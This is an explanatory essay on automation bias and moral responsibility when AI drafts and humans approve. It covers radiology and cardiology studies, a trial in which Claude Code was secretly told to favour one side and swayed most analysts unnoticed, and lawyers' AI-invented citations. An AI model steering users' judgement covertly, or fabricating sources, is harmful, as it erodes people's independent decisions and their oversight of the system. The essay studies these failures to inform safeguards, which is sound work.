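Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the bias's size. In that experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were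 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was fictional and erred in 30% of the later cases, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often a real product would mislead its staff.

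Skill can even be a disadvantage. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. An office that gives its hardest files to its best officer shouldn't assume that her skill will protect her from the same effect.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds and became less reliable while they were using it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

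In the last block the AI was always wrong, so a physician could be right only by disagreeing with it. Physicians were right more than half the time, much better than if they had approved every answer. But only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues also found that the physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some apparently doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

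Some of the physicians had to make their own classification before they saw the AI's. This technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing and many people recommend as a cure for automation bias, did not help here. In the last block these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The trial tested classification rather than drafting, so each sound had a right answer and the AI gave a short verdict instead of pages of argument. It was also a laboratory task where the AI failed more abruptly than most real products do, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. A draft might make automation bias worse, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

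### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The best evidence on questions without a right answer comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), using a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what.

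Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The analyst had to estimate the effect and recommend either extending or ending the service.

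Five decisions along the way had two defensible answers each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms and compare their levels | Compare how much each group of farms changed |
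| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its side in hidden instructions, which also told it to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, none of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

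The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the first four decisions, which were about method. The agent persuaded them without deception, by making a reasonable case for one option and seldom explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77% of the decisions it stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

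Analysts who had already taken a side were harder to sway, but they still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably protect anyone from being swayed.

### How to read the flip rate

The figure of 86% looks more dramatic than it is, because someone who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with a coin flip half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore calculated a flip rate, which measures how far the share of people choosing an option changes when the AI favours that option instead of its rival:

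flip rate = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose 100 analysts have an agent that favours yield per hectare and another 100 have one that favours yield per unit of cost. If 86% of each group follow their agent, 86 analysts choose yield per hectare in the first group and 14 in the second. The flip rate is 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points, the same as in the trial.

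The two options don't have to be equally popular to produce these figures. If 95 analysts had chosen yield per hectare in the first group and 23 in the second, analysts would have chosen the agent's option 95 times in the first group and 77 times in the second. The average would still be 86%, and the flip rate would still be 72 points.

If we assume that nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, 72 of every 100 decisions depended on the coin, and the other 28 would have come out the same way whichever side the agent took. Half of those 28 matched the coin by chance, so 86 matched it in total. If a few analysts reacted against the agent, it influenced more than 72 of the 100 decisions, though some of them in the opposite direction.

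The flip rate shows that a large majority of the choices depended on what the agent favoured, but it can't show which analysts would have chosen differently.

### The effect on the recommendation

The agent's direct effect on the fifth decision, the recommendation itself, was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a course if the agent favoured it. If the agent had no influence on the recommendation, an effect at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the trial doesn't establish that the agent swayed the recommendation directly. It doesn't rule it out either, because each analyst made only one recommendation but four decisions about method.

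Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to make a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate, such as extending a service that fell short of the board's threshold. The effect was 23 points but even less certain (p = 0.110).

The agent's preferences could still affect the recommendation less directly, though. In a supplementary analysis, the sides that the coin had assigned on the four method decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst can therefore weigh the final question for herself and still reach the agent's answer, because the agent's earlier preferences helped produce the estimate she is weighing. A benefits officer who personally decides every claim from the model's summary is in much the same position.

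Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 participants had begun. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. Late registration could hardly have produced a 72-point effect by itself, but it is a reason to be careful with the borderline results. The 82% figure was exploratory in any case.

The study was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of analysis experience. An agent told to promote one side may also push harder than an ordinary one.

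Even when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside the experiment, nearly everyone who used that model would therefore get the same choices. Fifty analysts at different organisations might all measure yield the same way, and a reader who compared their reports would mistake this for independent agreement. According to IT之家, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

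IT之家 also reports that, in the trial, 55% of the analyses by people who did not use AI had serious flaws of method or coding, compared with 6% by people who did. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. However, the coin flips decided only which side the agent favoured, not who used AI, so the two groups may also have differed in skill or effort. Still, the gap in flaws is large enough that the agent probably did prevent some mistakes. If so, it made the analysts more careful about questions with right answers, while giving them less say over questions without one.

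### What people think they contributed

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others.

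This need not be dishonest. Someone who accepts a good argument and later repeats it can fairly claim to believe it, and few people keep track of where each of their reasons came from. But as Turner points out, it makes self-report a poor measure of influence. An employer who asked these analysts how much they had relied on AI would have learned little about the 72 points.

Even before AI, people were bad at keeping a suggested answer from swaying their judgement. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listing price swayed them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

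Experiments on writing assistants that used older models found a similar influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant suggested text favouring one side argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. The task is close to approving a draft a few words at a time, since the writer accepts or ignores each suggestion.

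Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later tested the idea again with more than 2,500 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and found the same kind of attitude shift on subjects such as the death penalty.

Draxler and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that people who had AI write postcards for them generally did not feel that the text was theirs, but tended not to name the AI as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

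The writers in Draxler's study knew that the machine had done the work but did not credit it. In the 2026 trial, more than half of the analysts felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. The groups may have differed because a postcard consists of its wording, while an analyst can let the agent write all the code and still think of the conclusion as hers. Asking approvers whether a decision feels like their own may therefore be least reliable for the decisions an employer most wants to know about.

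### When following the machine makes sense

None of this shows that people should follow AI less. Suppose the model drafts 100 decisions on benefit claims and 90 of them are correct. An officer who signs everything gets 90 right. Another officer reviews each draft and, like the doctors in the message simulation, catches about a third of the errors, so she corrects three decisions. If she also overturns five correct drafts, she gets 88 right. Her review helps only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils, and she has 90 correct drafts to review but only 10 wrong ones.

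*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impression, and accept wrong ones that match that impression. Critics of human review conclude that if an AI consistently outperforms people at a task, a human reviewer adds only noise.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Five cardiologists read heart scans with and without AI guidance. None of them accepted its recommendations consistently, but in general those who accepted more of them improved more. Two improved significantly. The average score across all five rose from 0.865 to 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

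The saving may be larger where AI writes the whole report. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) covers a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports on heart scans. The AI's reports were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard, and the cardiologists checking them couldn't tell which drafts came from the AI. If they had redone each reading from scratch, patients would have waited longer for much the same report.

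Counting correct decisions leaves out how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly refusing sickness benefit to someone who can't pay her rent is worse than wrongly asking for a second bank statement, so an officer who introduces five minor errors but corrects three serious ones may still be doing good work. Reviewers can also have bad reasons to follow the model. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit, so agreeing may be prudent for a doctor even when she thinks the AI is wrong about the patient.

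When a question has no right answer, an analyst can follow the agent's choice without making a mistake, and she saves time. For example, yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost may both be defensible measures of productivity. But a cooperative that hires an analyst with twenty years' experience of rural programmes may want her own view of what productivity should mean. If she follows the agent, the cooperative gets a view it could have had for much less money.

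Whether a person's trust changes with the evidence is a better sign of sensible reliance than a high rate of agreement, which is also compatible with abdication. Someone who relies on a model sensibly will follow it less once it starts to fail, and could say in advance what would make her stop. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that they had reached that point.

Another sign is whether she knows what she turned down. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. That is a sensible standard for judgement calls, but an examiner would have to apply it carefully, because the analysts in the trial could explain their choices fluently only because the agent had supplied the explanations. Asking them for the best argument for the option the agent never defended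 would reveal more.

It also matters whether an officer chose which tasks to leave to the model. One officer might accept the model's arithmetic after checking fifty calculations, but still decide about excuses herself. Another might let the model do both because the queue is long. Both could sign the same letters, but only the first has judged which tasks to trust the model with.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

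Making people form a view first has been studied the most, with mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions in a task about replacing ingredients in meals, but people liked the most effective designs least. The heart-sound trial found no benefit among physicians, and those who committed to an answer first did worse in its last block. One possible reason is that a first guess protects people only if they have grounds to be confident in it, which they may not have when a heart sound is hard to interpret.

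The trial of analysts gives some indirect evidence that stating a view first helps with judgement calls. Analysts followed the agent's side 86% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when they had already taken the opposite side. However, nobody told them to take a side early, and people who do so unprompted probably have stronger opinions to begin with. An officer who enters a tentative view only because the software requires one may give way more easily.

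Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants, either before or after they used the writing assistant, that it might be biased, but these participants' attitudes still shifted. A banner on the benefits officer's screen saying that AI can make mistakes would be easy to add, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

More precise instructions work better, at least on the agent. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) had agents analyse whether an exposure affected how many people got a disease. When the exposure was alcohol, the agents always concluded that it did. When it was a vaccine, they concluded this only 12% of the time, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also explained which measurements came after the exposure.

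That study used prompts in place of human users, so it can't show what an approver would do with the result. It does suggest that someone who knows the right analysis should specify it before the agent starts. But more than half of the original gap remained even with both clarifications.

### Remedies that still need a test

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask what the user thinks before it states a preference. It could also show the user each point where it makes a choice. These suggestions follow from their results, because the agent influenced users by arguing one side first, but they did not test a two-sided agent.

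Such an agent could still favour one option by writing a livelier paragraph for it, and an analyst in a hurry would pick up on the preference. Two-sided drafts also suit judgement calls better than cases with a clear right answer. If the applicant's savings are plainly over the limit, a well-written argument for granting the claim could mislead an officer who would otherwise have correctly refused it.

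Users can do some of this themselves. KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before prompting, to ask for the best argument for the other side, and to record which alternatives the agent suggested and which they examined themselves. Turner would add a standing instruction to the file that coding agents read at the start of a project, telling the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These habits take almost no effort, and with them the analysts who neither took a position nor asked about alternatives would have had to do at least one of the two.

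Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that teams decide which questions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. A benefits office might let the model handle dates and sums, with spot checks, but require its officers to use the file to decide on excuses and exceptions before they see any draft.

Neely wants executives who cite human oversight as a safeguard to prove it by planting known errors in the work, measuring how often reviewers catch them, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Like Baum and Laux, he recommends looking for patterns across many decisions. The physicians judged one sound at a time, but a hospital that tracked the AI's accuracy would have quickly noticed it fall from 90% to 60%, if the hospital learned the correct diagnoses.

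Nicholson Price, who wrote *Humans in the Loop* with Crootof and Kaminski, would go further for some medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he urges the US Food and Drug Administration and medical organisations to evaluate how AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Once a product is in use, experts would audit random samples. Clinicians would no longer have to check every output, which makes sense if their checks catch little, but errors outside the sample would reach patients.

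Both proposals need more cases than a manager might expect. If the benefits office plants ten faulty letters and an officer catches two, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. With fifty planted letters and ten catches, the range narrows to between 10% and 34%, which is enough to conclude that she misses most errors. To also measure her colleagues' judgement, the office could invent files about late applicants with debatable excuses, then give half the officers a draft that refuses the claim and the other half a draft that allows another month. This would give the office its own flip rate without putting any real applicant at risk.

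## Whether the approver is morally responsible

When an applicant loses a benefit because of an error in a letter the officer signed, whether the officer deserves blame depends largely on what she could have done and known. Her final say over the letter and the legal duties that come with signing don't settle the question. The office can learn from planted errors that her signature is a weak safeguard, but not whether she is to blame for missing a real error of the same kind.

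### Control and knowledge

Control and knowledge are the two usual conditions of moral responsibility. Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

With ordinary machines, the operator usually meets both conditions. She can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results when she uses it as described. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

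Matthias argues that machines that learn during use break this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will get shorter overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm to which a machine contributed and for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

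Unlike the lift, a model that drafts letters usually doesn't keep learning while an office uses it. But much of the argument still applies, because the model's supplier can't predict what it will leave out of a particular summary.

### Does a signature close the gap?

Draft-and-approve seems to prevent such gaps, because no letter leaves without a person's approval. Matthias considers this solution in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it, because the system is meant for places without an expert. If an expert were available for every machine, he adds, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

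His objection doesn't fully hold for letters. Checking a draft can take less time than writing one, so an office with plenty of experts may still want the model. But the objection applies to thorough checking, because reading every file would use up most of the time the model saves. The more time the office wants to save, the less the approver will know about what she signs.

Matthias also thinks that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do. The model has more information than the officer because it has processed the file and she has seen only a summary. But she could get the same information by opening the file, so her ignorance of the doctor's note doesn't automatically excuse her. It is a good excuse if she had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, or no time to look.

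### Three senses of responsibility

People who disagree about the officer may also mean different things by "responsible". Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinctions. An outcome is attributable to someone if it traces to her. She is answerable for a choice if others can properly ask for her reasons. She is accountable if others may blame or punish her.

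The office's records settle attributability because they show who signed the refusal. Whether the officer is answerable depends on what the applicant asks. If asked why she didn't open the file, the officer can truthfully say that she had ninety seconds and the summary looked complete. But she can't give a reason why the applicant's doctor's note made no difference, because she never weighed it. The officer's manager could still discipline her for the refusal, fairly or not.

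Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. Walton, an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, reports Daniel Tigard's argument that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when a gap would arise and that its supposed harms are exaggerated. Tigard and Königs are largely right about attributability when AI drafts and a human approves, since someone always signs. Walton replies that finding someone to hold responsible doesn't make up for the fact that nobody exercised judgement.

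### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define what people need beyond a place in the loop. They write mainly about weapons, where a person's only task might be to push a button when a light comes on. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For people and machines together, this gives two necessary conditions:

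- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so it would behave differently if these were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give good results and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

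We can test tracking in the benefits office by treating the officer and the model as one system and comparing two late applications that differ only in whether a doctor's note excuses the delay. The office should grant the excused claim and refuse the other. Because the summary omits the note, the officer signs the same refusal for both, so the system doesn't track a reason that matters. Like the classifier, a model that recommended refusing every late application could still be right most of the time if most late applicants had no good excuse.

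One missed note wouldn't put the whole system beyond human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a system respond to human reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, and they expect more responsiveness in sensitive settings such as healthcare. Those reasons don't have to be the officer's own. If she wants to excuse every late applicant but the law doesn't allow it, a system that follows the law can still be under human control.

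Tracing requires one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The supplier's engineers may know that summaries sometimes omit medical letters, but assume that officers open the file. The officer knows that applicants will hold her responsible, but assumes that the summary is complete.

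Half an hour of training on what the summaries leave out might fix this. The officer would then understand both things, but with ninety seconds for each letter she could do little about the omissions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipate this problem and want designers to investigate whether people are able and motivated to do their part in practice.

### Control without judgement

Walton argues that a system can meet both conditions even though nobody exercised the judgement that matters. In his example, a firm trains an AI system on its hiring records to predict whether an applicant will be a "high performer", and a recruiter uses the resulting ranking to decide whom to advance. She can override the ranking, and people at the firm understand how the system works. But the records already reflect a view of merit, and nobody has asked whether that view suits this job.

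Walton calls this view the evaluative frame of the decision. The outcome is attributable to several people, but none of them can give their reasons for choosing the frame, because none of them chose it. He calls this an answerability gap.

A defender of meaningful human control could reply that a system with a bad view of merit doesn't track the relevant moral reasons, so it fails the existing test. Walton answers with a case in which the frame is correct. A system sorts support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The operator follows the order without deciding how good a prediction must be before she acts on it, so she hasn't judged anything.

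This example separates judgement from correctness, but it makes the missing judgement look harmless. If everyone accepts the definition, an operator who doesn't think about it hasn't clearly wronged anyone. Walton's objection is stronger when people disagree about how to frame a case. If a summary presents a claim as a missed deadline rather than an illness, the applicant can fairly ask who decided that the deadline mattered more.

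Walton accepts that this person can be someone above the officer, as long as they set the frame for this kind of decision. The office's policy team could decide that medical evidence excuses a late application and check that the model's drafts reflect this. The team could then answer for the rule, and the officer for applying it. A supplier's general preference for short summaries would not be enough. Zeiser's account of owning a decision requires insight into a tool's values. Walton's is more demanding because it requires somebody to have made the choice.

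Walton lists five points at which people tend to skip this judgement: the purposes a system serves, the standards for its output, and the checking, acceptance and final form of that output. He used AI models to draft sections of his own paper, and he declares that he directed and revised the drafts, verified every claim and citation against primary sources, and is answerable for the final form. The benefits officer could also declare that she is answerable for the final form of her letter, but she could not declare that she verified it.

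### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator of an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame, even though she had limited control over the system. This can happen by design or by accident.

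One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps, which made the accident worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one important tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. The benefits officer is in a similar position when her screen shows a tidy summary and no sign of the doctor's note.

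Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. But video showed the safety driver glancing down at her lap before the crash, and the press soon focused on her. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

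The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, so she bears some of the blame. Elish writes about how the public sees accidents rather than who is legally liable, and she doesn't claim that operators do nothing wrong. The crumple zone helps explain why operators get too much of the blame, but we can't use it to judge how much they deserve.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already spent months on the causes.

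People could blame either the software or the officer for wrongful refusals. They would probably blame the software if an audit found hundreds of summaries that left out doctors' notes. But if one applicant lost her home and a newspaper printed her refusal letter, they would probably blame the officer whose name was at the bottom.

Walton thinks blame "runs downhill" to the person least able to refuse it. If that person is dismissed, the next officer will get the same summaries and the same ninety seconds, even though the dismissal may look like accountability. He also points out that Elish's operators had too little control, while an approver can have full control over the outcome and still not use her judgement.

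### Accepting the job of approver

An approver's greater control supports the harsher view that anyone who accepts the role takes on responsibility for whatever she approves, even carelessly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer comparisons that help to justify this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew what she was relying on. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty in an emergency.

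By this reasoning, the officer's responsibility can trace back to the day she agreed to sign a letter every ninety seconds. She is at fault for approving carelessly every time she signs a letter unread, even though most of those letters do no harm. An employer who took this seriously would try to change the habit before it harmed an applicant.

How much blame an approver deserves depends on what she knew when she approved the draft. Suppose one officer learned in training that the AI's summaries omit documents, but signs anyway because she wants to go home early. Another signs after her manager assured her that the summary covers the whole file. Both miss the same doctor's note, but the first officer is much more to blame.

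The pilot's duty has a similar limit. He has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them made a mistake he couldn't have discovered, that person is responsible. Agreement also counts for less if the officer would have lost her job by refusing, although she could still have told her manager that she had no time to check.

### Less credit, the same blame

If the officer approved an excellent letter instead, few people would praise her for it. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, argues that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. AI can make all of these unnecessary, so credit becomes harder to earn. But people can deserve blame for a bad result just by being reckless or negligent, whether or not they used AI.

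An approver can still earn credit for checking. If the officer spends ten minutes on a file and finds the doctor's note, she has done skilled work. But the finished letter won't show that work, and a manager who counts only letters will think she is slow.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees with this asymmetry. Their 1,802 participants in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses a model personalised with Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

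Using the standard model instead of writing without AI lowered Robin's credit for the helpful post by about 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. Blame for the harmful post did not fall significantly in any of these countries, and in Britain it rose by 11 points. A programming error ruled out the same comparison in Singapore. Personalising the model restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States, presumably because participants felt that some of Robin's earlier effort had gone into the post. In China, Robin did not get significantly more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one.

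Using AI reduced the credit participants gave Robin but not the blame. That is better evidence of an AI effect than participants giving more blame than credit, which they did even when Robin didn't use AI. Robin chose to use AI and to skim the post. People might be more lenient towards an officer whose employer had chosen the software and set the pace.

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about an author who had a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how much authorship and responsibility participants gave the author, but whether it came from a person or an AI did not. However, participants gave a human assistant more authorship and responsibility than an AI that had provided the same help.

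If people hold an author less responsible the more help the author gets, but hold an AI assistant less responsible than a human one, some of the responsibility seems to disappear. This is only suggestive, because the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, and an AI-assisted novel doesn't harm anyone in the way a wrongful refusal does. But if some responsibility does disappear, public opinion would contain something like the responsibility gap Matthias described.

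### Sharing responsibility with the employer and the developer

The officer didn't choose the ninety seconds or design the screen. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that generative AI doesn't eliminate responsibility but redistributes it, and sometimes makes it harder to see who among the developers, deployers and users has it. In the benefits case, each of them made a different choice:

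| Who | What traces to them | What they can explain | When blame is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | The signature | Why she didn't open the file | If she had reason to doubt the summary and could have checked it or raised the problem |
| Her manager | The pace of work | Why each letter gets ninety seconds | If the manager should have known that this left no time for checking |
| The supplier | The summary and the screen | Why the screen doesn't list omitted documents | If the supplier knew about the omissions and gave no warning |

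Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support holding the supplier responsible in this way. They argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, so designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

A person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink when others share it. If two inspectors skip the same safety check, each is as careless as if the other had done it. In practice, though, each person may use the others as an excuse. The officer blames the queue, the manager cites the supplier's accuracy figures, and the supplier points out that the contract requires a human to review every letter. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

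*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for addressing responsibility gaps during software design. It defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control, and calls for at least one person to have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. The method uses a table to record how the system behaves, each person's role, where a gap could arise, and what requirement would close it. For the benefits office, one row might record that the model selects the evidence and the officer approves the letter without seeing what the model left out. The requirement would be to list the omitted documents beside every summary.

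Experts rated requirements produced with this method higher on average than those from a standard approach on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and Mao and colleagues have not validated the method in a real industrial project.

Even with good requirements, an omission may go unnoticed, and the applicant may ask why her doctor's note didn't count. The officer can explain why she signed, the manager can explain the pace, and the supplier can explain how the summaries work. None of them can answer the applicant's question, because nobody considered the note. The office can't supply a reason afterwards, but it can have someone read the whole file, decide the claim again and give reasons for the new decision.

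It can also repay what the applicant lost in the meantime without first finding someone to blame. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

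## Professional rules that make the signer answer for the draft

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for what it says, so if the filing cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge doesn't have to find out whether a person or a machine invented it. Software projects and scientific journals have similar rules, and consulting firms take on a similar duty in their contracts. These arrangements establish who answers for a text before anything goes wrong, so there is usually no need to work out who decided what it says.

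### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every motion and similar paper. By filing the paper, the signer certifies that she believes, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. She also certifies that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to.

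In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a signing lawyer can't leave this inquiry to a trusted colleague. The signature represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment", so a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it has made a false statement about her own work, unlike a customer who signs a car rental contract without reading it.

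The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advice rather than binding law. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes getting AI to draft a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the time the AI saved. Lawyers can therefore bill for careful review, whereas a benefits officer with a queue of cases often isn't paid for it.

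The English ruling in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either put in fake citations deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. They didn't need to decide which, because either was serious enough for contempt proceedings. They referred her to her regulator instead of starting those proceedings. In the other case, a client had done the legal research with AI and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

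### Twenty-three invented citations

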